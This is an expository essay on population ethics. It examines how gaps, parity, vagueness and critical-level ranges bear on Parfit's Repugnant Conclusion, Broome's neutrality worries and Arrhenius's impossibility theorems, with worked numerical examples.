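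If population A is to be better than any number of drab lives, there must be more than one persistent gap. Suppose a large enough gain in numbers produces an improvement at every step except the one from level 60 to level 59. Then some population at level 60 is better than A, and for any population at level 59, some population of drab lives is better. Since A is better than those drab lives, the population at level 60 is better than the one at level 59, so there is no gap between them.

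Thresholds explain how a gap can persist. If one permissible ranking has its threshold between levels 60 and 59, adding people at level 59 may make the larger population better on every other ranking, but never on that one, so the larger population can become almost better without becoming better.

The drawback, as Thornley described, is that these gaps never close, unlike a gap between two jobs, which closes when the salary for one of them rises enough. With a persistent gap, 10¹⁰⁰ people would still not be better than a thousand people whose lives are only slightly better. Handfield and Rabinowicz raised this in 2018 as a problem for anyone who relies on gaps to defend a lexical difference between the first and last populations, and making the gaps vague does not remove it. A complete ranking would have a worse problem, since it would make the thousand people better than the 10¹⁰⁰, rather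 than merely not worse.

Gaps do not need to persist in every series. Chang describes one that starts with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life, until about 1,050 people have lower-class lives. The last population seems worse than the first, although a vast number of lower-class lives might be better than 1,000 upper-class ones. If enlarging the populations closes the gaps, the series ends with a vast population, and we can accept that this population is better than the first. Chang uses such cases to argue that Parfit's lexical view cannot answer all arguments of this kind. That seems right, but gaps without lexical superiority can still answer them.

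### Parity

Chang's own answer is that some neighbouring populations in the series are on a par. She begins with a principle she calls Compensation, that a large gain in numbers can make up for a small loss of quality. Chang points out that the gain may only lift a population from being worse to being on a par, although people tend to assume that it makes the population better. Similarly, if someone runs out of vanilla for a cake and adds orange essence instead, the cake may be no worse than the usual one without being better.

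Chang thinks parity explains this better than incomparability. Take two neighbouring populations, P and Q, and let P+ have the same quality of life as P and as many people as Q. P+ is comparable with P, and Q differs from P+ only by a slight loss of quality. She finds it hard to believe that such a small difference could make Q incomparable with P. Her chaining argument for parity relies on the same principle about small differences, so anyone who doubts the principle in that argument can doubt it here too.

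Chang accepts that some cases of parity must persist. To explain how, she groups populations into "neighbourhoods of value", each of which matters in its own way. "Extremely large numbers of lower-class lives" might be one, and "vast numbers of lives at subsistence" another. If these two neighbourhoods are on a par, then every population in one is on a par with every population in the other. Increasing a vast population at subsistence leaves it in the same neighbourhood, so the parity remains.

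Chang gives a parallel example about pain. Sixty-five years of excruciating torture would leave you unable to live anything like a normal life, and so would seventy years of slightly milder torture. Chang considers the two on a par, because after such damage a few more years make no difference to the comparison. If the sixty-five years were slightly less painful, they would be better than before but still not better than the seventy years. So, by the small-improvement test, the original two experiences are not equally bad.

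This explanation leads Chang to say that a billion lives at subsistence are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand such lives. She thinks the extra lives still add value, but that the character of the neighbourhood "swamps" it. This is hard to reconcile with Parfit's view that every extra life worth living makes the world better, and with Chang's own claim that P+ is better than P because more people have lives of the same quality. If larger numbers are always to count in favour of a population, persistent parity therefore seems to need the permissible thresholds of Hájek and Rabinowicz, or something like them.

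### Vagueness

The Continuum Argument resembles the argument that one more pound never makes a person rich. Parfit rejected the comparison in 2004. The steps in an argument about a vague word supposedly make no difference, he said, whereas each step in his own argument supposedly makes the world better. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, replies that we can restate any argument of Parfit's kind in the form of a sorites. Call a level of wellbeing "super" if some number of lives at that level would be better than world A:

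1. The first level below A's is super.
2. If one level is super, so is the next, because a large enough gain in numbers makes up for the slight loss.
3. So the drab level is super.

Each step now supposedly makes no difference to whether a level is super. Thomas also gives an example where the mistake clearly comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic", although each step supposedly makes an improvement. In this example, one pleasure outdoes another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and its total intensity is greater. The series starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure lasts twice as long as the one before at a slightly lower intensity. Each new pleasure seems to outdo the last, and "outdoes" is transitive. But the series ends with a barely noticeable pleasure, which is never ecstatic and so cannot outdo the first.

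On the supervaluationist theory of vagueness, every sharpening of "ecstatic" has a cut-off, but its place varies between sharpenings. The claim that a given pleasure is better than the one before it is therefore true on nearly all sharpenings, which helps to explain why we believe it. Applied to populations, this diagnosis uses the same mathematics as Hájek and Rabinowicz's account. Their rankings become sharpenings of "better", and "almost better" becomes "better on almost every sharpening". Hájek and Rabinowicz accept this as an alternative, but prefer gaps because they think people may reasonably give quality and numbers different weights.

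Thomas points out that we can accept both vagueness and parity. Some neighbouring populations may really be on a par, while it is indeterminate which ones are. For each pair, it may then be nearly true that the larger population is better, which explains something that parity alone does not. His case for vagueness is weaker where it relies on the form of the argument, because an argument can look like a sorites without involving vagueness. John Broome's example is a row of coins, each heavier than the next by an amount that no scales can detect. It seems that if one coin is heavier than average, the next must be too, yet "heavier than average" has a sharp boundary.

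### Lives that differ only in length

Parfit allows that comparisons can be precise when only one measurable thing changes. A pain that lasts twice as long at the same intensity might be exactly twice as bad. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo uses this concession against Parfit. He describes a series in which the lives stay equally wonderful but become shorter and more numerous at each step, until they last perhaps one minute. Because the lives don't differ in quality, Fanciullo sees no room for imprecision and therefore no gaps. It follows that some vast number of people who each live for one ecstatic minute would be better than world A.

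Parfit had already suggested that such a conclusion would be significantly less repugnant than the original, since some of the best things in life would still exist. Fanciullo finds it objectionable anyway. He also argues that Parfit's view implies a revised version nearly identical to the Repugnant Conclusion, and so does not avoid the problem.

A defender of Parfit could question whether only the length of the lives changes. Nobody can bring up a child or form a deep friendship in one minute. If each short life is just like part of a long one, the long lives must consist of something like uninterrupted ecstasy, and these are not the lives Parfit wanted to protect. Even then, the series trades the length of lives against their number. Even if one person's pain is twice as bad when it lasts twice as long, it does not follow that ten eight-year lives are as good as one eighty-year life. Fanciullo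 assumes that only total time matters, but someone who thinks there is no exact rate of exchange between length and number can expect gaps here too.

### Broome's objection that the argument is invalid

All of these answers assume that the Continuum Argument is valid and look for a false premise. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the ranking is complete. Parfit's premise, as Broome states it, is that for every population of good lives there is a better population at some lower level of wellbeing. Applying this premise repeatedly gives a series of better and better populations at lower and lower levels. But the series need not reach the drab level, because the steps may keep getting smaller. For instance, each level in the series 100, 80, 70, 65, … is half as far above 60 as the one before, so the series never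 reaches 60. Broome calls the assumption that such a series must reach the bottom the Continuum Fallacy. He also finds it in one of Larry Temkin's arguments, which starts with torture and ends with the mild discomfort of a hangnail.

A simple formula shows that the premise can be true and the conclusion false. Let the value of n billion people at level w be w × n/(n + 10). World A, with 10 billion people at level 100, has a value of 50. To be better than A, a population at level w needs more than 500/(w − 50) billion people:

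| Level of wellbeing | Number needed to be better than A |
|---|---|
| 99 | more than about 10.2 billion |
| 75 | more than 20 billion |
| 60 | more than 50 billion |
| 51 | more than 500 billion |
| 50 or lower | no number is enough |

This is an ordinary utility function, so the ranking has no gaps, and it changes continuously with wellbeing. It also satisfies Parfit's premise, because the value of any population is below its level of wellbeing. We can therefore always choose a slightly lower level that is still above this value, and a large enough population at that level is better. Yet no number of drab lives is better than A.

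The formula also doesn't treat level 50 as a special threshold in the quality of life. Broome points out that the limit can differ for each starting population. Here, 100 million people at level 100 have a value of only about 0.99, so more than a trillion people at level 1 would be better. Under this formula, enough people at level 1 can therefore outweigh a small population of excellent lives, but not a large one.

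### Finitely many steps

The argument becomes valid if the steps have a fixed size. Suppose a slight loss means one level of wellbeing, and enough extra people can always make up for it. Then 99 steps lead from level 100 to level 1, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Hájek and Rabinowicz discuss this version, and Parfit seems to have had it in mind too, since he also states the assumption for any slight loss of quality. Broome's charge of invalidity applies better to the wording of Parfit's official premise than to the argument most people find troubling.

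Broome replies that the stronger premise is false if there is a limit above the drab level. In the example, it fails between levels 51 and 50, because a population of 501 billion at level 51 is slightly better than A, but no population at level 50 is better than A, however large. He thinks we find the stronger premise attractive because we confuse it with the weaker one, that for every population, some loss is small enough for numbers to make up for it. The stronger premise is that some fixed loss is small enough for every population. Similarly, an arrow in flight always has some distance left to travel, but there is no fixed distance that it always has left. Broome adds that many people reject even the weaker premise, because they think that adding people is neither good nor bad.

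This may explain why some people accept the stronger premise. But at the step from 51 to 50, a complete ranking makes 501 billion people better than any number of people who are one level worse off, and many people find that hard to believe even when they aren't confused about the logic. Smaller steps would not help, because any finite series of fixed steps that crosses the limit has a step like this.

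Broome also argues that gaps do nothing to block the argument. A gap can persist only if no number of people at the next level would be better, and that requires the same kind of limit. Since the limit alone refutes the Repugnant Conclusion, he thinks it makes no difference whether the populations on either side of it are unranked. His logic is right, but gaps still affect how much we have to believe at the step that crosses the limit. With a persistent gap, the population at the higher level is not better than every larger population at the lower level. That was Parfit's reason for introducing imprecision, and Broome's argument does not remove it.

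Parfit would also object that, in the formula, each extra person adds less value than the last. Broome answers that a limit need not mean diminishing value, since we could choose a different numerical scale on which each extra person adds the same amount. But no scale of real numbers can give each extra drab life the same value and still represent the ranking, because A is lexically superior to drab lives. Parfit could accept the limit and give up real numbers, as he does for lexical views in general.

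Broome's case does not depend much on wellbeing being continuous. If wellbeing came in tiny indivisible units, no series of levels could keep getting closer to a limit, so Parfit's argument would be valid. The premise could then fail, but only for populations far larger than any that could ever exist. In the example, if the smallest unit were a millionth of a level, the premise would first fail at level 51 for a population of about 510 million billion people.

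## Adding people: parity and a range of critical levels

Many people reject the Continuum Argument at its first step because they think that adding people is neither good nor bad. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this view the intuition of neutrality. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it is that we favour making people happy, but we are neutral about making happy people. For example, if safer roads save someone from an early death, that person may go on to have children and grandchildren. The descendants will usually have far more wellbeing in total than that person, yet Broome knows of no economist who has counted their wellbeing when valuing road safety.

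A shortage of resources doesn't explain the attitude. New people use resources that others could have had, but so do existing people, and we go to great lengths to keep them alive.

The intuition has limits. Nearly everyone thinks it is bad to add a person whose life is full of suffering, and some people think it is good to add a person whose life is extremely good. Broome describes a neutral range of wellbeing levels between these extremes. Adding a person at a level in this range makes the world neither better nor worse, as long as it doesn't affect anyone else.

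### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

If the neutral range contains more than one level, adding a person within it cannot always leave a world exactly as good as before. Suppose the range contains levels 2 and 4. Let A be a world without the extra person, B the same world with that person at level 4, and C the same world with that person at level 2. If B and C were each exactly as good as A, they would be exactly as good as each other. But B is better than C, because the extra person is better off and everyone else is equally well off.

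1. If adding someone at a neutral level leaves the world equally good, B and A are equally good, and so are A and C.
2. Equal goodness is transitive, so B and C are equally good.
3. But B is better than C, because it is better for one person and just as good for everyone else.

There can therefore be at most one level of wellbeing at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. At every other neutral level, the world with the extra person must be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the world without them. The example is a small-improvement test, since raising the extra person from 2 to 4 improves C without making it better than A.

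### A range of critical levels

The total view can accommodate such gaps if we subtract something for each person. For a population of n people with levels of wellbeing w₁, …, wₙ and a critical level c, let

V_c = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c).

With a single critical level c, this is an ordinary utility function. Adding a person increases the total if their level is above c and reduces it if their level is below c. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga emphasise that a critical level need not be the level of a neutral life. If c is 3, a life at level 2 can be worth living for the person who has it and still make the world worse.

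To get a neutral range, we use many critical levels at once. One population is at least as good as another exactly when its V_c is at least as high for every c in the range. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, calls this critical-band utilitarianism and uses a range from 0 to 5. The functions V_c form a multi-utility set, but V₀ and V₅ are enough to determine the ranking. V_c is total wellbeing minus c times the number of people, so each function in between is a weighted average of V₀ and V₅. A population that scores at least as high as another on both therefore scores at least as high on every function in between.

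| Comparison | V₀ | V₅ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 10, or 50 people at 1 | 100, or 50 | 50, or −200 | The 10 people are better |
| 10 people at 10, or 200 people at 1 | 100, or 200 | 50, or −800 | Gap |
| No change, or lower one person by 1 and add a person at 3 | 0, or 2 | 0, or −3 | Gap |
| Add four people at 1, or add one person at −10 | 4, or −10 | −16, or −15 | Gap |

Ten people at level 10 are never worse than any number of people at level 1, because each person at level 1 lowers V₅ by 4. The view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in this case. But once there are more than 100 people at level 1, V₀ is higher for them, so the ten people are no longer better. Nebel calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of mediocre lives would not be worse. Parfit wanted a stronger result, because he believed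 that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones.

We could get that stronger result by starting the range at 3 instead of 0. Adding people at level 1 would then lower a population's value at every critical level. But adding three people at level 1 would also be worse than adding one person at −1, even though the three would have lives worth living and the one would not. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

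Starting the range at 0 leaves only a weaker version, shown in the last row of the table, in which adding four people with lives worth living is not better than adding one person with a terrible life. Adding only three people at level 1 would be better than adding the one at −10, so the fourth person, whose life is also worth living, removes the advantage.

In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley lists assumptions that leave little room for a formula without these results. The assumptions include transitivity, separability, indifference to who the people are, and the claim that enough good lives at any level can outweigh any given population. Together with the existence of neutral levels, they lead to a sum of this kind, except that we may first rescale each person's wellbeing, for example to give priority to the worse off.

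### Greedy neutrality

In the third row of the table, one person loses something and another person comes into existence at a neutral level. A bad change and a neutral change should together be bad, but the result is a gap. Broome says that such neutrality is "greedy", because it swallows the loss. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates the problem with four small worlds:

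| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

The problem does not depend on the formula. It arises for anyone who thinks that 1 and 3 are both in the neutral range:

1. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and everyone ends up equal.
2. If A were at least as good as C, A would be better than B. But B is just A with Cain added at a neutral level, so A is not at least as good as C.
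3. A is better than D, because Eve is better off in A. If C were at least as good as A, C would be better than D. But C is just D with Cain added at a neutral level, so C is not at least as good as A.

There is therefore a gap between A and C, even though Eve is worse off in C and the only other difference is a neutral addition. A neutral addition can also prevent a gain from making the outcome better. If Eve's level rises from 4 to 5 and Cain comes into existence at level 3, V₀ goes up by 4 but V₅ goes down by 1.

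Adding more people can keep larger gains or losses to existing people from making an outcome better or worse. Suppose that Adam falls from 30 to 3 and Eve from 40 to 3, while a hundred other people come into existence at level 3. V₀ rises from 70 to 306 and V₅ falls from 60 to −204, so the change is not for the worse, even though it is a disaster for everyone who already existed.

Broome's main worry is about global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people ever live. The change in population will probably be large, because such changes tend to continue through later generations. If adding and removing people is neutral but greedy, global warming will probably be neither good nor bad overall. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that there is no neutral range. But without one, we have to put a value on changes in population, and we can't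 assume that global warming is bad, because its effect on population might be good enough to outweigh the deaths.

He tries to solve the problem by discounting, which gives less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. But if this applied to all times, the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars would be much worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. He has more hope for the idea that the intuition is partly about responsibility. A couple may do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better.

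Rabinowicz replies that Broome uses "neutral" in two senses. A change is neutral in the weaker sense if it makes the world neither better nor worse. It is strongly neutral if it also never affects how the world compares with others, so a world that was worse than another is still worse after the change. Greediness shows only that adding people is not strongly neutral, and Rabinowicz never claimed that it was.

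Rabinowicz is right that greediness does not contradict neutrality in the weaker sense. But we could ignore changes in population only if adding people were strongly neutral, meaning that it left the world exactly as good as before. This is possible at no more than one level of wellbeing, so no view with a neutral range can provide strong neutrality.

Broome's view has the same practical problem. In *Weighing Lives*, he holds that there is a single critical level but that it is vague which level it is. If 1 and 3 are both candidates, the disaster for Adam and Eve raises the total from 68 to 204 at a critical level of 1 but lowers it from 64 to 0 at a critical level of 3, so Broome has to say that it is indeterminate whether the disaster makes the world worse. Rabinowicz asks why this is any more credible than a gap, and Broome admits that the two views make it equally difficult to know what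 to do.

Thornley's version of the objection is harder to answer. It starts with ten people at level 100 and adds 501 people at level 1, whose lives contain a little happiness and nothing bad. It then compares this population with ten people at −100. V₅ is −1,054 for the happy population and −1,050 for the miserable one, so the happy population is not better. It is much harder to believe that adding mildly happy people could cancel the whole difference between bliss and agony than that adding people could make up for someone's loss.

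### Two versions of the parity view

In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash distinguishes two views on which a world with extra people in the neutral range is on a par with the world without them. One understands parity as rough equality. The other, which Rabinowicz holds, defines parity in terms of fitting attitudes. Qizilbash thinks both views can answer Broome, though in different ways.

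Broome also objects that the neutral range is wide, which seems a more serious problem for rough equality. If we add a million people, total wellbeing is 4.8 million higher with them at level 4.9 than at level 0.1. It is strange to call both worlds roughly equal to the world without these people. Qizilbash argues that we can interpret or adjust the rough-equality view to meet this objection. In *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality* (2007), he also argues that parity may fit Broome's intuitions about neutrality at least as well as vagueness does.

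A wide neutral range is not a problem if parity consists in permissible disagreement, because reasonable people can disagree widely. In Rabinowicz's model, each critical level in the neutral range gives one permissible preference ranking. In the example of Adam, Eve and Cain, someone who sets the level at 1 prefers C to A, someone who sets it at 3 prefers A, and someone who sets it at exactly 2 is indifferent. Since either preference is permissible, A and C are on a par. Rabinowicz also allows more cautious rankings, which use part of the range instead of a single level. Someone who uses all the levels from 1 to 3 has no preference between A and C but is not indifferent either.

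On this account of value, Broome's theory implies that only one ranking of worlds is permissible, though it is indeterminate which one. Rabinowicz finds this too dogmatic. Some people favour adding a person whose life would be modestly good, while others require a better life, and he sees no reason why only one of them should be right. Rabinowicz rejects Broome's collapsing principle, so the edges of the range can still be vague.

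### Why would numbers of people create a gap?

Broome thinks parity is also an ad hoc explanation here. In the usual examples of gaps, different values conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, for instance, had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. Adding a person, however, seems only to add more of the same value.

Rabinowicz answers that the gap can be explained without a conflict, because different preferences are permissible. Nebel replies that we still need to know why they are permissible. If the extra people have lives worth living and nobody else loses anything, what reason is there to prefer the smaller population? Different critical levels describe the disagreement but don't provide a reason for either preference.

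Nebel proposes a tradeoff constraint, under which two things are on a par only if each is better than the other in some way. He objects to meeting this constraint by counting each critical level as a way of being better, which he compares to counting a pundit's approval as a way one president can be better than another.

Equality might provide a genuine conflict, because adding people at a low level can make a world less equal. But the formula also produces gaps where there is no inequality. Compare ten people at level 2 with twenty people at level 3. Within each population everyone is equally well off, and people in the larger one have higher wellbeing. Yet the larger population scores higher on V₀, by 60 to 20, and lower on V₅, by −40 to −30.

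The fact that the populations are good for different people doesn't explain why they are hard to compare. If it did, a world containing only Ann at level 4 should be on a par with a world containing only Ben at level 4. But raising Ben to level 5, or by any smaller amount, makes his world better than Ann's, so the two original worlds were equally good rather than on a par.

Parfit once suggested that a difference in size itself makes populations harder to compare, so that an extra life improves the world only if it is good enough to overcome a margin of imprecision. Nebel objects that, by the same reasoning, adding some bad lives would not make the world worse. But if one person exists at level −1, adding a second at −1 clearly does make it worse. Parfit could say that even a slightly bad life is enough to overcome the margin, but then it is unclear why a slightly good life isn't. He later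 dropped the suggestion, partly because of Nebel's arguments.

Nebel's case against size as an explanation is strong but doesn't refute the neutral range. Many people believe that we have a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. Someone could accept this asymmetry as basic and start the range at 0 for that reason, but this would leave the asymmetry unexplained. Broome can't easily use this weakness against the neutral range. Nebel argues that comparisons are usually vague for the same reason that things are on a par, which is that several dimensions have no exact weights. For instance, it can be vague which of two patches is redder because redness depends on hue, brightness and saturation. A vague critical level has no such source, so Broome's view is also ad hoc.

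Another explanation, from Rabinowicz, is that some lives are neither better nor worse than non-existence for the people who live them. If the neutral range consists of these lives, adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. Rabinowicz thinks this also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because a wide range separates lives worth living from lives worth not living, so no life worth living is almost bad.

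Nebel grants that a life with much happiness and much suffering might be on a par with non-existence, since there may be no exact rate at which happiness makes up for suffering. But this reason doesn't apply to a lizard that has two minutes of mild pleasure and no pain. Its life seems barely worth living, and on Rabinowicz's view enough such lives would be better than any number of excellent human lives.

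### Parity between dimensions of wellbeing

Conflicts between values are easier to find within lives. The critical-range formula cannot represent them, because it gives each life a single number. As Thornley points out, it also ranks any two populations of the same size, since it subtracts the same amount from both. It would therefore have to fully rank Parfit's doctor and his two writers. Nebel and Thornley both give each life several scores instead.

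Nebel keeps the claim that a population is better if it contains more wellbeing, but denies that real numbers can measure wellbeing. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart thought that a life with the faint consciousness of an oyster would be better than any excellent human life if it lasted long enough. If so, a population of people with excellent lives would be worse than an equally large population of long oyster-like lives. Suppose the oyster-like creatures instead kept dividing like amoebae, so that each life was short and barely worth living but far more of them enjoyed the same faint pleasure. This change hardly seems to make things worse, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel thinks McTaggart is wrong. If no length of time could make the oyster's life as good as the human one, wellbeing has a lexical structure, and the total view need not lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

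His model uses pairs of scores like those in Thornley's lexical view, with important goods first and trivial goods second, so an excellent life can again be (1, 0) and a drab life (0, 1). A strict lexical order would make one excellent life better than any number of drab lives, which Nebel finds absurd, so he uses thresholds. Suppose these are 5 for important goods and 1,000 for trivial ones. Population X is then at least as good as Y in either of two cases:

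- X leads by more than 5 on important goods.
- X has at least as many important goods as Y, and either it has at least as many trivial goods too or its lead in important goods is more than 1/200 of its shortfall in trivial goods.

| Excellent lives | Better than | Gap with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fewer than 200 drab lives | 200 or more |
| 3 | fewer than 600 drab lives | 600 or more |
| 5 | fewer than 1,000 drab lives | 1,000 or more |
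| 6 | any number of drab lives | none |

In Nebel's ranking, six excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones, but one excellent life is not. Jensen's result rules this out for rankings that are both complete and separable. Nebel's ranking is separable but incomplete. Its gaps satisfy the tradeoff constraint because they arise only when one population has more of the important goods and the other has more of the trivial ones.

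Separability still has the drawback that no number of drab lives can be better than even one excellent life. Nebel thinks we can accept this, because the best things in life, such as love and shared projects, require other people, so a very small population could hardly contain excellent lives. A harder objection is that some important goods seem to come in tiny amounts. If virtue is one of them, enough slightly virtuous people might outweigh a few very virtuous ones. Nebel suggests that the most important goods may be ones a person either has or lacks, such as freedom or a meaningful life, even if it is sometimes vague whether someone has them.

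With thresholds, unlike critical ranges, doubling two populations can change how they compare. Three excellent lives are neither better than, worse than nor equal to 700 drab ones, but six excellent lives are better than 1,400 drab ones. No set of utility functions that add up a value for each life can represent this, because doubling both populations also doubles the difference between their values. Any such function that ranks the six lives above the 1,400 must also rank the three above the 700. The ranking still has a multi-utility set, as every ranking does, but some of the functions in it cannot be sums over people.

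Nebel's proposal is also inconsistent with the intuition of neutrality, because each extra drab life adds (0, 1) and so makes the world better. His gaps can still prevent a loss from making the world worse, but only if the world gains something of a different kind, as when a thousand drab lives replace an excellent one.

Thornley's alternative keeps real numbers but makes the exchange rate between good and bad things imprecise. In a simple version, a life has a score h for happiness and a score s for suffering, and its value is w × h − (1 − w) × s, where the weight w can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6. One life or population is at least as good as another if its total value is at least as high at every weight. For instance, if one life has h = 4 and s = 1 and another has h = 10 and s = 6, neither is at least as good as the other. The first has the higher value at a weight of 0.4 (1 against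 0.4), and the second has the higher value at 0.6 (3.6 against 2).

A life with no happiness and no suffering has a value of zero at every weight, so adding it leaves the world exactly as good. Adding a life with some happiness and no suffering always makes the world better. Adding mildly happy people can therefore no longer cancel the difference between bliss and agony. Only added lives that contain something bad can prevent a gain elsewhere from making the world better overall.

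But this view implies the Repugnant Conclusion for Parfit's drab lives, since they contain nothing bad. Ten lives with scores of (100, 0) have a total value of 1,000w, and more than 10,000 lives with scores of (0.1, 0) have a higher total at every weight.

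## What gaps do to the impossibility theorems of population ethics

Every ranking of populations proposed so far has some implication that is hard to accept. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems which show that this is unavoidable, because no ranking can meet all of a short list of attractive conditions. The proofs compare populations in a circle until they reach a contradiction, so one might hope that a gap somewhere in the circle would prevent the contradiction.

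### Four conditions that conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out what he considers the simplest of the theorems. Its four conditions compare populations that differ only in how many people exist and how well off they are:

- **Quality.** Some population in which everyone has the same very high wellbeing is at least as good as any population of people with very low positive wellbeing.
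- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any three levels of wellbeing and any number of people at the highest. For some larger number of people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups were at the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
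- **Dominance Addition.** Adding people whose lives are worth living, while making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.

A ranking that meets Quality avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Inequality Aversion is weaker than its name suggests, since it rules out, roughly, only views that give the best off absolute priority. Arrhenius notes in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that someone can accept it and still think that a hundred people must rise from level 0 to level 10 to make up for one person who falls from 20 to 10.

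Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, proves in three lines that the conditions conflict. Suppose that N people at level 100 are a population of the kind that Quality requires, and that a thousand times as many people at level 1 are enough for Inequality Aversion. Then compare four worlds:

| World | People and their level of wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Excellent | N people at 100 |
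| Mixed | N people at 101, and 1,000N at 1 |
| Twos | 1,001N people at 2 |
| Threes | 1,001N people at 3 |

1. By Dominance Addition, Mixed is not worse than Excellent.
2. By Inequality Aversion, Twos is at least as good as Mixed.
3. By Egalitarian Dominance, Threes is better than Twos.
4. By Quality, Excellent is at least as good as Threes.

Steps 2 to 4 and transitivity imply that Excellent is better than Mixed, which contradicts step 1.

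This argument does not require the ranking to be complete, so a ranking with gaps cannot meet all four conditions either. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, made the same point with a theorem that explicitly allows incomparable populations. The theorem also replaces Dominance Addition, which some people reject because adding badly off people creates inequality, with two conditions that are harder to deny. The first is that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad lives. The second is that if enough people fall from excellent lives to barely good ones, raising one person from a slightly bad life to a barely good one cannot make up for it. Giving up transitivity does not avoid the impossibility, because *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove such theorems without it.

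### Two gaps in every cycle

Gaps do change how a condition fails. A complete ranking that fails a condition has to contradict it. The total view, for example, ranks Threes above Excellent, although Quality requires Excellent to be at least as good. A ranking with gaps can fail Quality without contradicting it, by leaving the two worlds unranked. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", but Quality is not satisfied, because a gap between Excellent and Threes means that Excellent is not at least as good as Threes.

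Dominance Addition is an exception because it requires only that Mixed is not worse than Excellent, which is true when there is a gap between them. Thomas mostly uses a stronger version, which requires Mixed to be at least as good as Excellent. Eckersley's proof also needs every condition in the cycle to have this form.

He proves, in what he calls an uncertainty theorem, that a ranking that contradicts none of the conditions in the cycle must have gaps where at least two of them require comparisons. As in Handfield's proof about the Continuum Argument, if only one pair were a gap, the other comparisons would together rank its two members. Suppose the only gap is between Mixed and Twos. Then Mixed is at least as good as Excellent, which is at least as good as Threes, which is better than Twos. So Mixed is better than Twos, which means that the pair is not a gap and the ranking contradicts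 Inequality Aversion.

Two gaps can be enough. On the critical-range view with levels from 0 to 5, the four worlds score as follows:

| World | V₀ | V₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100N | 95N |
| Mixed | 1,101N | −3,904N |
| Twos | 2,002N | −3,003N |
| Threes | 3,003N | −2,002N |

On both functions, Threes scores higher than Twos and Twos scores higher than Mixed, so Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion hold. Excellent has a gap with each of the other worlds. The two gaps in the cycle are therefore at Dominance Addition and Quality, and the view contradicts neither condition. Eckersley mentions Broome's vague critical level as another view that seems to meet his bound. On that view, every sharpening fails at least one condition, so it is true that some condition fails, but it can be indeterminate which.

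The count of two gaps is for a single cycle, but the conditions cover all populations, so the total number is much larger. Suppose someone wants to keep Quality, Egalitarian Dominance and the weaker version of Dominance Addition, and accepts a failure of Inequality Aversion. A gap between Mixed and Twos when Mixed has 1,000N people at level 1 is not enough. If Twos were at least as good as Mixed with a million times N people at level 1, we could run the argument again with that number. Twos must therefore fail to be at least as good as Mixed however many people are at level 1. Unless Mixed is better, there must be a gap for every such number, which makes it a persistent gap like those in the Continuum Argument.

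With the stronger version of Dominance Addition, Mixed has to be better than Twos whatever the numbers, so there can't be a gap here. Parfit could accept this, since the move from Mixed to Twos destroys everything that is best in life, as in his Up Down Argument. He needs gaps for smaller losses, such as a fall from 101 to 99, where it is much harder to believe that the equal world is worse.

### Probabilities instead of gaps

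Eckersley's other theorem is for someone who thinks that there is a correct complete ranking but does not know which one it is. This person can give each complete ranking a probability. In a cycle of n conditions, at least one condition then fails with a probability of at least 1/n. Eckersley derives this from the limits that transitivity places on the probabilities of pairwise comparisons, but there is a shorter proof:

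1. No complete ranking meets all n conditions, so each ranking fails at least one.
2. The probability that a condition fails is the total probability of the rankings that fail it. If we add up these totals for all n conditions, we count every ranking's probability at least once.
3. The probabilities of the rankings add up to 1, so the sum in step 2 is at least 1.
4. If n numbers add up to at least 1, one of them is at least 1/n.

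For the four conditions above, the bound is 1/4. Four simple rankings reach it: the total view, the average view, maximax (which ranks populations by the wellbeing of the best-off person) and complete indifference (which ranks all populations as equally good).

| Ranking | Worlds from best to worst | The only condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Threes, Twos, Mixed, Excellent | Quality |
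| Average view | Excellent, Threes, Twos, Mixed | Dominance Addition |
| Maximax | Mixed, Excellent, Threes, Twos | Inequality Aversion |
| Complete indifference | All equal | Egalitarian Dominance |

If each ranking has a probability of 1/4, each condition fails with probability 1/4. Giving the total view less weight would make Quality less likely to fail, but would make some other condition more likely to fail.

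Hardly anyone would give complete indifference a probability of 1/4. If we are certain of Egalitarian Dominance, at least one of the other three conditions must have a probability of failure of at least 1/3. The theorem also rules out some opinions that seem modest, such as being 90% confident in each of the four conditions. The probabilities of failure would then add up to only 0.4, which is impossible for any probability distribution over transitive complete rankings.

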